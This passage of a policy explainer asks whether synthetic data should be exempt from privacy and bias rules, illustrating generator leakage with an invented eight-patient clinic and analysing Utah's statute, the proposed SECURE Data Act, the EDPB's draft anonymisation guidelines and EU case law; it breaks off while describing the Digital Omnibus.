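# Should synthetic datasets be exempt from privacy and bias rules?

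## What synthetic data is and what a safe harbor would remove

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to real records. A hospital that may not share its patient files can fit such a model (the generator) to the files (the source data), use it to produce a table of invented patients, and share that table instead. Ideally, an analyst would get much the same answers from the table as from the files. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) traces the idea to two 1993 proposals by the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little, who wanted a safer way to publish survey data. The US Federal Reserve Board first used it in 1997, the US Census Bureau has since adopted it for several products, and start-ups now sell it as a service.

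Privacy law restricts what an organization may do with data about identifiable people. If synthetic records describe nobody, there is nobody for those restrictions to protect. Some legislators have accepted that reasoning. The Utah Code's *Definitions* includes synthetic data in "deidentified data", which the state excludes from its definition of personal data. How well the reasoning holds depends on what a generator retains about the people in its source data.

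### How a generator turns real patients into invented ones

Take a clinic with eight patients, all made up for this example.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30s | F | Asthma |
| 2 | 30s | F | Asthma |
| 3 | 30s | M | Asthma |
| 4 | 60s | F | Diabetes |
| 5 | 60s | M | Diabetes |
| 6 | 60s | M | Diabetes |
| 7 | 60s | M | Asthma |
| 8 | 80s | F | Porphyria |

Patient 8 is the unusual one. Nobody else at the clinic is in their eighties, and nobody else has porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder.

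The simplest generator records the proportions in each column and draws each column's values independently. Half its patients are women, half have asthma, and one in eight is in their eighties, but age is no longer related to diagnosis, so the output is of little use for research. Patient 8's combination appears with probability 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/8, or an average of once in 128 draws.

A better generator keeps the link between diagnosis and the other columns. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, the textbook "naive Bayes" model. The clinic counts how often each diagnosis occurs with each age band and, separately, with each sex. To make a record, the generator draws a diagnosis, then an age in the proportions found among patients with that diagnosis, then a sex in the same way. The generator draws asthma half the time. A quarter of the asthma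 patients are in their sixties and half are women, so one draw in sixteen (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2) is a woman in her sixties with asthma. The clinic has no such patient, which is what people hope for from synthetic data.

The only porphyria patient in the counts, Patient 8, is a woman in her eighties, so whenever the generator draws porphyria, it fills in her age and sex with certainty. It therefore reproduces her full record in one draw out of eight, sixteen times as often as before, and a release of eight synthetic records has about a two-in-three chance of containing her row. The generator stored only two small tables of counts, not her record, but her diagnosis is rare enough that the counts determine the rest.

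The statistician Reiter gives a similar example in *Synthetic Data*, using four yes-or-no variables. If only one real person has the value zero on all four, and an agency draws synthetic records at the frequencies observed in the real data, a synthetic row of four zeros shows that such a person exists. But a row that is unique in the synthetic data may match several real people or none, as Drechsler and Haensch point out. An outsider looking at the clinic's output cannot tell the real octogenarian from the invented asthma patient without knowing something about how the generator works.

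Working generators handle many more columns. Cormode and colleagues survey the main families:

- Marginal-based generators extend the scheme above: they keep counts for selected combinations of columns (called marginals) and draw records that fit those counts.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks in competition, one turning random noise into records and the other trying to tell those records from real ones.
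- A diffusion model adds noise to real records step by step, learns to reverse the process, and then applies the reversal to pure noise.
- Language-model generators write table rows out as text, train a pretrained model further on that text, and have it write new rows.

More complex models capture more of the relationships that researchers want, but they can also memorize more about individuals. *A primer on synthetic health data* (Bartell, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) describes a rough trade-off between fidelity and privacy across methods. Developers can reduce the privacy risk by adding calibrated random noise while they fit the generator, usually under a mathematical standard called differential privacy. Most of these methods, in their basic form, do not guarantee differential privacy.

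### Products that share the name

The label "synthetic" covers files with very different risks. In fully synthetic data, every value comes from the model. In partly synthetic data, the publisher keeps the real people's records and replaces only some of the values. The Federal Reserve did this in its Survey of Consumer Finances, replacing the monetary values most likely to identify someone. Partial replacement usually preserves more of the data's analytical value, but *Comparing fully and partially synthetic data sets for statistical disclosure control* notes that it also raises disclosure risk, because true values remain. Suppose the clinic kept everyone's real age and sex and redrew only the diagnoses, each from those it had seen in the same age band. Patient 8 would get porphyria every time, since hers is the only diagnosis in her band. A partly synthetic file can also be almost fully synthetic.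 Reiter describes one in which the Census Bureau synthesized around 600 variables and left only a handful unchanged.

Another kind of synthetic data uses no personal records. Synthea, an open-source program, simulates the medical histories of imaginary patients from models of how people live and fall ill. MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* argues that this protects privacy because a dataset made without any individual's data cannot contain any. That is right about this kind of simulation, but the argument doesn't apply to a generator fitted to patient files. A law that uses one term for both treats the second as if it were as safe as the first. From here on, "synthetic data" means data from a generator fitted to real records.

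Privacy also depends on how users get the data. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that until about 2022 vendors typically produced one synthetic dataset, handed it over and discarded the model. Many vendors now sell access to the generator, so customers can draw as many records as they like or ask for records of a particular type. A single file of eight rows leaves patient 8 out about one time in three, and when her row does appear, its frequency is weak evidence of how many real patients it represents. A customer who draws ten thousand records from the naive Bayes generator will see her row about 1,250 times. If that customer also knows that the clinic has eight patients, they can calculate that the row stands for exactly one person.

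Researchers therefore state a threat model before they measure risk, specifying what the attacker can see, already knows, and wants to find out. Cormode and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: the published data alone, the ability to sample the generator ("black-box"), and access to its internal parameters ("white-box"). The attacker's aims also have standard names. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's details and tries to tell whether that person's record was in the source data. In attribute inference, the attacker uses known facts about a person, such as patient 8's age and sex, to learn an undisclosed one, such as her diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers whole source records.

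These do not matter equally in every case. Reiter doubts that people are harmed when others learn they answered a general government survey, but he does not extend that doubt to surveys of people with a particular illness.

### What falls outside privacy law, and how

US statutes generally refer to deidentified data, meaning data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. European and British law refers to anonymous data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, define these as data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Removing names is not enough to make data anonymous. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the data are only "pseudonymized" and remain personal data under EU law. Ganev and De Cristofaro stress that fitting a generator to personal data is itself processing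 of personal data, even if the law treats the output as deidentified or anonymous.

A safe harbor is one of two kinds of route by which a data holder can reach the exempt category. It treats anyone who meets a stated condition as compliant, or as outside the law, without examining the particular case. The best-known example in this field is in the US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The eCFR's current text, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists 18 kinds of identifier that a hospital must remove to qualify. They include names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year, exact ages over 89, and places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a zip code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The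 last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

The clinic's real table, with patient 8 in it, contains none of the 17 specific items, so only the catch-all and the knowledge condition could stop the clinic from publishing her row. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) illustrates the knowledge condition with a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. The hospital knew that the press had reported the birth, so it could not claim the safe harbor. A local newspaper story about patient 8's illness might have the same effect. Without one, her protection depends on someone at the clinic noticing that her row is distinctive.

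HHS concedes in its guidance that properly deidentified data keep a "very small" risk of identification, yet the HIPAA Privacy Rule places no limits on their use or disclosure. The department also explains that a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies of re-identification methods, since the safe harbor was meant to give hospitals a simple method. Research on attacks therefore matters most when lawmakers choose the condition for a synthetic data safe harbor. Once that condition is law, a hospital that meets it can keep publishing data even after reading about new attacks.

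The alternative is a case-by-case standard, under which a reviewer works out what a recipient could do with a particular release. HIPAA also allows this, through an expert's finding, and the European test of anonymity works in broadly the same way. Such a review would probably catch patient 8, but it costs money and takes time, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

A safe harbor for synthetic data would be simple, like HIPAA's, but it would depend on where a file came from rather than on what is in it, as HIPAA's list does. Files from both of the clinic's generators would qualify, though one generator exposes patient 8 sixteen times as often as the other.

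### Privacy duties and bias duties

Privacy duties apply only to data about identifiable people, while duties concerning bias mostly apply to systems and decisions. A lender that is barred from discriminating by race must comply in every lending decision, whether its scoring model was built from real applicants' data, synthetic data or no applicant data at all. Some bias duties do cover data, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of certain high-risk systems examine their training data for possible bias. But a statute that classifies synthetic data as deidentified would generally leave the lender's duty not to discriminate unchanged. An exemption from bias duties would need its own provision and justification, presumably that synthetic training data lead to fairer systems.

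The two aims can also conflict. A generator that never produces a porphyria patient protects patient 8 very well, but a diagnostic tool trained only on its output will have no examples of her disease. Bartell and colleagues warn that differential privacy is likely to drop outliers that may have been critical to the findings in the real data.

### The three positions

Some people would exempt all synthetic data because they think the remaining risk is small and easier sharing would bring large gains. Others would judge each release by the risk that someone could use it to identify a person or learn about one. A third group would apply privacy and bias rules however an organization produced its data, arguing that the people in the source data and the people affected by later decisions have the same interests either way.

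Much of this disagreement is about values, but a good part depends on facts that researchers can measure. If attackers with realistic access can rarely tell who was in the source data, or learn what those people never disclosed, then case-by-case review adds little protection and the class exemption looks sensible. If attacks do work, it matters whether a holder can separate safe releases from unsafe ones in advance, either by checking how closely the synthetic records resemble real ones or by building in differential privacy, and how much accuracy is lost in doing so. For the bias duties, it matters whether gaps between groups shrink or grow when a system learns from synthetic records instead of real ones.

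## The case for exempting synthetic data as a class

The case for a class exemption starts with how synthetic records are made. MOSTLY AI, which sells synthetic data generators, says its software samples every row from fitted probability distributions, so no row has a one-to-one relationship with a real person. Older methods instead publish real records with parts deleted or blurred.

Synthetic data can protect someone like Patient 4, the only woman in her sixties in the clinic's table. If the clinic publishes the real table, which has no names, a neighbor who knows she is a patient can find her row and learn that she has diabetes. If the clinic instead publishes records from its naive Bayes generator, about a third of the women in their sixties in those records will have asthma, so the neighbor can guess diabetes but can't be sure.

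Patient 8 lacks that protection, but supporters of an exemption can answer that the law already allows riskier releases. HIPAA's safe harbor might well let the clinic publish its real table, which is certain to include her row, while a synthetic file may leave it out. Supporters can argue that it would be odd to regulate the safer file more strictly.

But that comparison is fair only when both files have the same columns. HIPAA's list requires hospitals to remove exact dates and small geographic areas. If an exemption depended only on how the data were made, a hospital could publish synthetic patients with birth dates and full zip codes. Each extra column gives the generator more information about each person that it could reproduce.

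### Certainty, cost and access

Under a case-by-case standard, a company that wants to share data must predict how a regulator will later judge the risk. A cautious company will often decide not to, even when the risk is slight. A class exemption removes that guesswork. In *Utah Updates Consumer Privacy And Protection Acts With AI-Focused Provisions* (2024), the law firm Akin praised Utah's exemption for giving organizations certainty and suggested that other states might follow.

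As synthetic data get cheaper to produce, the total cost of review also rises because there are more datasets to examine. A hospital that releases one file a year can pay an expert to examine it, but a vendor whose customers generate new datasets every day can't do that for each one. This is a good argument against reviewing every file but a weaker one against requiring any review, since an expert could examine the generator once, along with the kinds of access customers will have.

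Most of the expected benefits come from wider access to data. According to MOSTLY AI, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tried out the company's software on half a million real cancer records and produced two million synthetic ones. Researchers in different countries could work on the same synthetic records without each applying for the real files. LNDS, Luxembourg's national data service, worked with the country's statistics office to make synthetic versions of the 2021 census, which counted more than 643,000 residents. A start-up with no customers could test a fraud detector on a bank's synthetic transactions, which it would otherwise be unlikely to see.

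Some supporters also expect synthetic data to make systems fairer. A generator can produce extra records for groups that are scarce in the source data, and MOSTLY AI lists better fairness and inclusion among the technology's benefits. This is the most likely argument for relaxing bias rules, although the company asks policymakers for wider access to data.

### Who makes the case

Vendors make this case most forcefully. Synthesized, which won a Commission tender for synthesis software, advertises that nobody can reverse-engineer or identify real records from its output, because the output doesn't contain the original observations. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the clinic's generator can reproduce patient 8's row without storing her record. MOSTLY AI is more careful. It describes the lack of a one-to-one link between synthetic and original data, but adds that a privacy assessment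 "must not stop there" and has to consider advanced attacks.

Many vendors tell customers that their products meet the anonymization standard of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that there is no established standard for checking this claim. They report that half of the leading vendors rely entirely on similarity metrics, which measure how close the synthetic records are to the real ones.

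The JRC has given the position some official backing. In *Multipurpose synthetic population for policy applications*, Hradec, Craglia and colleagues (2022) judged that synthetic data can offer the best return on effort of the privacy techniques they compared. MOSTLY AI quotes stronger claims from the same report, including that synthetic data remove the "bureaucratic burden" of accessing sensitive data and "can be shared freely".

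The line about free sharing refers only to the synthetic cancer records, which the Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested for privacy before calling them shareable. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, those tests were similarity metrics, which they consider inadequate. The JRC's later work also combines support for synthetic data with checks. *AI Generated Synthetic Data in Policy Applications* (2024) describes synthetic replicas as "privacy-safe" but calls for rigorous quality controls and governance. Di Girolamo, Hledik and Pagano (2024) tested a synthesis product on financial data before the Commission released the results as open data. The JRC's work therefore supports using synthetic data widely more than it supports exempting them without a check.

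Ricciato (2024), in a presentation on a Commission website, did not share the Commission's optimism and recommended the opposite default. He said organizations should, as a precaution, treat the output of deep learning on personal data as personal data, because people cannot assess the privacy of a process they cannot interpret.

### Utah's definitions

Utah put the idea into its general privacy statute, the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, through a 2024 bill on artificial intelligence, SB 149. Three definitions in the Utah Code do the work:

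- Personal data are information that is linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identified or identifiable individual. They do not include deidentified data.
- Deidentified data are data that nobody can reasonably link to such an individual, in the hands of a company that meets three conditions. A separate clause adds that deidentified data "includes synthetic data".
- Synthetic data are data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that do "not contain personal data".

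These definitions are circular. The Act exempts organizations that HIPAA covers, so suppose instead that a large health-app company holds the clinic's eight records, and its generator produces a row for a woman in her eighties with porphyria. If that row isn't personal data, the file contains no personal data, so it counts as synthetic and therefore deidentified, which means the row isn't personal data. If the row is personal data, the file doesn't qualify as synthetic, so the special clause doesn't apply and the row remains personal data as long as someone could reasonably link it to patient 8. Both answers are consistent with the definitions, so a lawyer needs some other basis for choosing between them.

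On the broad reading, everything a generator produces is exempt, because a model invented each row and so no row is information about anyone. Law firms have tended to present the statute this way. In *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024), Orrick wrote that "synthetic data is not personal data" and advised companies to consider using it to avoid triggering US privacy law. Akin said that the bill let companies use data that the Act had not previously excluded. That is true only on the broad reading, because data that nobody could link to a person were already outside the Act before 2024.

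On the narrow reading, the company applies the ordinary linkability test first, and only a file that passes counts as synthetic data. The clause then creates no new exemption and only confirms that such a file is not personal data just because it was made from real people's records.

Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The broad reading gives the words "does not contain personal data" little effect, while the narrow one makes the synthetic data clause almost redundant. The narrow reading still seems better, because it is hard to define a generator under the broad one. A program that picks rows at random from the real table is a very simple statistical model, but its output consists entirely of real records, which nobody would want to exempt. Yet it draws patient 8's row one time in eight, exactly as often as the naive Bayes generator does. Exempting the generator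 but not this program requires looking at what the output reveals about people, as the narrow reading requires.

The same difficulty weakens the argument that an exemption would give companies certainty. The term "synthetic data" is broad, as Turner and colleagues (2026) note, and a class built on it does not give companies a very clear line. On the narrow reading there is no clear line at all, since companies must do the linkability analysis that the exemption was supposed to spare them.

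Even that analysis might not protect patient 8. Under the Act, an identifiable individual is someone others can "readily" identify. The company could argue that an age band, a sex and a diagnosis do not readily identify anyone. The answer might depend on whether her neighbors know she is ill.

### Do the promises and contracts still apply?

For ordinary deidentified data, the Act requires the company to take reasonable measures against anyone associating the data with an individual, to commit publicly to keeping the data deidentified and not trying to reidentify them, and to bind recipients by contract to do the same. Whether these conditions apply to synthetic data depends on what "includes" means. Synthetic data must meet the conditions if the clause gives them as an example of deidentified data, but qualify without meeting them if the clause adds a further category.

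The wording favors treating synthetic data as an additional category. Elsewhere in the same list, the legislature wrote that biometric data "includes data described in" the preceding subsection, which links the examples to the main definition, but the synthetic data clause has no such link. Combined with the broad reading, this creates a very wide exemption. A company could sell the output of any generator without checking whether it exposes anyone, promising not to reidentify people, or asking buyers to make the same promise. On the narrow reading, it matters less whether synthetic data is an additional category, because data that nobody can reasonably link to a person are not personal data, whatever the company has promised.

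SB 149 also left an incorrect cross-reference in the contract condition. The amended text required companies to hold recipients to the requirements in subsections (14)(b)(i) and (ii), but the bill had moved those requirements and used (14)(b) for its one-sentence clause on synthetic data, which has no subparts. The version in force since May 6, 2026 has the correct cross-reference.

The Utah Legislature (2026) amended the definitions again in H.B. 357, a bill about data from motor vehicles, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill renumbers the definition of synthetic data but does not change it or the clause that treats synthetic data as deidentified, so the circularity remains. It also rewords the contract condition so that recipients must comply with all of subsection (14)(a). This seems to mean a recipient who passes the data on must bind the next recipient too.

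### Which duties fall away

Most of the relief comes from the definition of personal data, because the Act's main duties apply only to such data and so don't cover an exempt synthetic file. The Utah Code's *Requirements for Controllers and Processors* lists these duties. A company must tell consumers what categories of personal data it processes, why, and with whom it shares them. It must let consumers opt out of the sale of their data and targeted advertising, and it must keep reasonable security. Before it processes sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, it must give consumers notice and a chance to opt out.

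Section 13-61-303, on deidentified data, adds fairly little. A company need not reidentify the data, or keep data in identifiable form, to answer a consumer's request. It may also refuse some requests that it can't reasonably match to a person's data, provided it neither sells those data nor uses them to recognize the person. The one remaining duty for a company that uses deidentified data is to take reasonable steps to honor any contractual obligations attached to them and to deal promptly with breaches. If synthetic data need no contract, that duty may require nothing.

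Fitting a generator to the source data remains regulated, but Utah's Act may restrict it less than that suggests. The Act does not restrict processing for internal research to develop a product, and a company could argue that fitting a generator counts as such research, though it would have to prove that the exception applied.

The exemption does not address bias. The Act's "nondiscrimination" provision only stops companies from penalizing consumers who exercise their privacy rights, for example by charging them more.

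Some of the arguments for an exemption also fit Utah's poorly. The Act generally applies only to companies that have at least $25 million in annual revenue and handle the personal data of many consumers, usually at least 100,000 a year. It excludes universities, nonprofits and the organizations that HIPAA covers. Small firms and academic researchers therefore gain little from the exemption unless larger companies become more willing to give them data. Hospital records, the subject of the most appealing examples, stay under federal law.

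Consumers cannot sue under the Act, so a court is unlikely to choose between the two readings unless the state brings a case.

### Utah's other definition

Utah's law on government data, in a separate chapter of the Utah Code, defines synthetic data differently, as artificial data that are generated from personal data and model the statistical properties of the original. The definition does not require the result to be free of personal data, and the chapter's definitions of anonymized and de-identified data do not mention synthetic data. A state agency that made a synthetic version of its files would have to apply the general test of whether the information can reasonably be linked to an individual.

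Output from a simulator like Synthea, which uses no patient records, is synthetic data under the consumer law but not under the government law. The naive Bayes file is clearly synthetic data under the government law, but its status under the consumer law depends on the disputed reading. Utah's legislators can evidently describe a fitted generator's output without implying that it is safe.

### Other states and Congress

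Utah appears to be the only state whose general consumer privacy law explicitly classifies synthetic data as deidentified. Other states use a general test, and neither Virginia's nor California's definition mentions synthetic data. Virginia's test is whether someone can reasonably link the data to a person or a person's device. California's also covers data from which someone could reasonably infer information about a particular consumer, which makes it harder to argue that a synthetic file falls outside the law merely because its rows are invented. Companies that follow Orrick's advice to use synthetic data to avoid "U.S. privacy law" would be relying on one state's disputed clause.

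The main federal proposal, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, also takes the general approach. Representative John Joyce introduced it in April 2026. The bill defines deidentified data as data that nobody can reasonably link to an individual or their device. It does not define synthetic data, so a company's synthetic file would have to meet that same test. The company would then have duties much like Utah's three conditions, and would also have to monitor whether recipients keep their contractual promises. These duties are not part of the definition, so a company that neglected them would break the law, but its data would not become personal data again.

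Unlike Utah's Act, the federal bill ties one civil rights duty to personal data by barring companies from processing such data in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. If synthetic training data counted as deidentified, that duty would not cover the training. The gap is small because the underlying anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and so would the duty once the company used the model on a real applicant's data.

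The bill would also override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expect this to displace state consumer privacy laws, and it would presumably displace Utah's clause too. In August 2026, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in a House committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

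### An early argument, with a condition

Five years before SB 149, Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger (2019) made a legal case for synthetic data in *Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* that many supporters of an exemption would recognize. They argued that anonymization removes information from a dataset and often leaves it both poorly protected and less useful, whereas a generator creates new records. They found that some existing privacy statutes overstated the risk of synthetic data leaking secrets and so blocked sharing that should go ahead, while others understated that risk and allowed sharing that should not.

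They concluded that synthetic data are a valid alternative to raw data "but not a cure-all", and recommended combining them with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Reitinger has since written that synthetic data are "no silver bullet", though still preferable to redaction in some respects. Their argument supports relaxing statutes that treat every synthetic file as if it were the source data. It gives much less support to the broad reading of Utah's clause, which would exempt the clinic's naive Bayes generator even though it had no added protection for patient 8.

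## The case for judging each release by its identification risk

Supporters of case-by-case review accept that synthetic data can be anonymous, but they want the holder to show that it is. They would ask what a recipient could learn about patient 8 from the clinic's file, whichever generator made it. European Union law already works roughly this way.

### When a person counts as identifiable

According to Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, the law does not apply to information that never related to an identifiable person, or to personal data processed so that the person is no longer identifiable. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

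The EDPB interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even if nobody knows their name. The Board gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person with both. At the clinic, "the woman in her eighties" identifies someone in the same way.

The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. Following the EU's Court of Justice, the Board says a holder can ignore a method of identification that is impossible, illegal or disproportionately laborious. But the holder must consider an illegal method if there is good evidence that people would use it anyway. A contractual promise is not a legal prohibition, and the Board would let it supplement technical protection but not replace it.

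The Board lists friends, colleagues and neighbors among the people who might identify someone. The health-app company would find it much harder to argue in Europe than in Utah that its file does not "readily" identify patient 8.

### The same file in different hands

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whose ability to identify people determines whether data counts as personal. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, but kept the key linking the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, said the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.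 The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data because it could not tell who had written the comments.

The Court agreed that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way of linking them to people. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that, in practice, one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. But the Court rejected the SRB's argument about its duty to inform people. That duty applied when the SRB collected the comments, which were then personal data in its hands.

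Suppose the clinic sends its synthetic file to a distant university whose researchers know nobody in the area. The file may well be anonymous data for the university. The clinic can look up the real patient behind the porphyria row, so the same file may be personal data for the clinic, with all the usual duties. It is less clear whether the clinic would have to tell its patients about the university. The SRB passed on comments that people had written, so the ruling doesn't apply easily to rows that a model generated.

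The EDPB sets several limits on this holder-by-holder view:

- A vendor that runs a generator on the clinic's behalf shares the clinic's perspective, so it can't argue that it doesn't know who the patients are.
- A recipient without the skill to identify people may still be able to hire someone who has it, and that counts as a means the recipient is likely to use.
- If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient too.

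If the clinic puts the file on its website, it has to assume that anyone may read it, including patient 8's neighbors.

### The Board's three criteria

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on July 7, 2026, to replace an opinion from 2014. The EDPB took comments until October 30 and does not appear to have adopted a final version since, so the details may change. The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual. The clinic's real table fails, because patients 3, 4, 7 and 8 each have a combination that nobody else shares.
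- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match the data to records about the same individual in another dataset, for example by sex, year of birth and partial postcode.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both "specific" and "meaningful". A specific conclusion is about one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data in question, and is not available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

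A holder can safely treat data as anonymous if they meet all three criteria. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

Record isolation is awkward to apply to synthetic data. The invented woman in her sixties with asthma and Patient 8 might both have unique rows in the clinic's file, but only Patient 8's row matches a real person. The clinic can tell these cases apart by checking the source data, but an outside reviewer can't. Linkage raises a similar problem, since a match with another dataset may be a coincidence.

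Inference is therefore the most useful criterion here, and the Board discusses synthetic data under it. In paragraph 82, the Board groups synthetic data with AI models because both may represent correlations in the original information instead of the information itself. Synthetic data fail this criterion if someone can query them with known facts about a person and learn something new that is specific and meaningful. At the clinic, someone might only need to filter the file for women in their eighties and read off the diagnosis.

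The Board adds in paragraph 79 that membership inference can reveal something by itself or be a step toward further inferences. In its example, someone works out that Alex's record was in a dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member.

### Two ways to apply them

Under what the Board calls the contextual approach, the holder asks what each likely recipient could do, given that recipient's access, knowledge and resources. This follows the legal test closely, but the holder may wrongly decide that data are anonymous because it overlooked something a recipient knew.

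The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients. Data fail the test if someone with the right information could, in theory, identify a person from them. The approach will sometimes treat anonymous data as personal, but a holder whose data pass can be more confident that the data are anonymous. The approach is optional, and a third party can't use a failure to prove that the data are personal.

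The Board suggests that a holder combine them by starting with the simplified approach, then looking at the context only for the attacks that seem possible. In its example, a research institute has a well-secured table of patient data. Someone who knew that a patient was in the table, and knew the patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode, could link the table to that patient. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but concludes that a leak is very unlikely to reach anyone who knows who was included. That seems reasonable, though it is a judgment about people the institute has never met. The Board recommends leaving a safety margin.

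### Removing one person and trying again

Many conclusions about a person come from other people's data. The Board describes a bank that learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay, then applies this to a new applicant. The bank draws a conclusion about the applicant from a dataset that never included them. Synthetic data that supported no such conclusions would be useless for research, so a reviewer has to distinguish between learning from someone's record and learning about people like them.

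Ideally, the reviewer traces how the inference works. If the process is too opaque, the guidelines offer a comparison, which footnote 43 sets out more formally. The released data, A(D), come from running a process A on the source data D. The reviewer removes everything about one person, John Smith, from D to get a second dataset, D′, and runs A on that too. The reviewer then tries to draw the same inference about Smith from A(D) and A(D′). If it works equally well on both, it cannot have depended on Smith's data. If it works only on A(D), it relied on his records, and the released data relate to him.

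The clinic can do this by hand because its naive Bayes generator is simple. Suppose a neighbor knows a patient's age band and sex, and looks at how often matching synthetic people have the patient's real diagnosis. The clinic then removes that patient's record, recounts, and checks how often the diagnosis appears again.

| Patient | Neighbor's inference | Share with that diagnosis, all eight patients included | Share without her record |
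|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A woman in her 30s has asthma | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | A woman in her 60s has diabetes | 67% | 0% |
| 8 | A woman in her 80s has porphyria | 100% | No matching records |

The neighbor can be just as sure of patient 2's diagnosis as of patient 8's, but only patient 8's record affects what the neighbor can infer. Asthma would still be the only diagnosis the clinic has seen in people in their thirties if patient 2's record were removed, whereas porphyria would no longer appear in the output without patient 8's.

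Patient 4 is a harder case. She is the only woman with diabetes, so without her record the generator gives every woman in her sixties asthma. The neighbor's guess depends entirely on her record, but the neighbor can only be two-thirds sure of it. The EDPB requires enough confidence in an inference, in the circumstances, for someone to treat the person differently, but it does not set a percentage. An insurer might act on a two-in-three chance while a neighbor might not, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about her.

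Her record matters this much because the clinic is tiny. In a hospital with hundreds of diabetic women in their sixties, removing one would barely change the proportions. But even there, if only one patient had a rare disease, it could appear in the output only if her record was included.

The comparison also has practical limits. It requires the source data, so an outsider who has only the synthetic file can't run it. If the holder has deleted the source data, the Board lets the holder show instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large. Most generators are partly random, so a single pair of outputs might differ by chance, and a careful reviewer would need to produce many pairs. Each comparison also covers only one person, so checking everyone in the JRC's trial on half a million cancer records would mean refitting the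 generator half a million times. A reviewer would more likely test the most unusual patients and hope that they are the most exposed. Differential privacy builds on a similar comparison, but limits the difference mathematically for everyone at once.

### Every patient, for as long as the data exist

Under paragraph 36, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. A file that hides seven of the clinic's patients but exposes patient 8 contains personal data. The clinic must treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles the exposed part separately. A good average privacy score therefore doesn't show that a dataset is anonymous.

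The Board does require the attacker to know which result to trust. It says that a method that infers one employee's salary correctly, but doesn't indicate which employee's, is not effective enough to violate the criterion. That requirement may not protect Patient 8, because if every synthetic woman in her eighties has porphyria, an attacker who knows how the generator works has good reason to believe the result.

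Data can also stop being anonymous as attack methods improve and more background information becomes available. Once the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, the data are personal again and the holder is accountable for what it does with them. The Board calls periodic reassessment good practice. It also expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed for attacks and speed up the search for background information.

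Reassessment helps less once a file is public, because the clinic can take the file off its website but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. This is a reason to be stricter about public releases than about access that the clinic can later withdraw.

### Assuming that someone will try

The EDPB warns data holders against assuming that nobody would bother to identify a person, such as an elderly patient at a small clinic. It reasons that motives are hard to prove, that they change, and that people sometimes identify others by accident.

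In its guidance on anonymization, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), assumes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can search the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask people who might know more, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and does not commit crimes. If such a person would be likely to succeed, the data are not anonymous.

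An intruder who saw a woman in her eighties with porphyria in the clinic's file might be able to find out whether she was real from a local newspaper story or a chat with a neighbor. The test has the advantage of being concrete, since the clinic could pay someone to spend a week trying to identify people from the file.

The intruder test is less suited to some attacks on synthetic data. Working out whether someone's record influenced a generator can take statistical modeling that an ordinary intruder would not know how to do. But if AI agents can do that modeling, as the EDPB expects, the difference between a competent amateur and a specialist matters much less. A test that still assumed the intruder had only search engines and libraries to work with would understate the risk.

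### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have added the holder-by-holder view to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organization that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.

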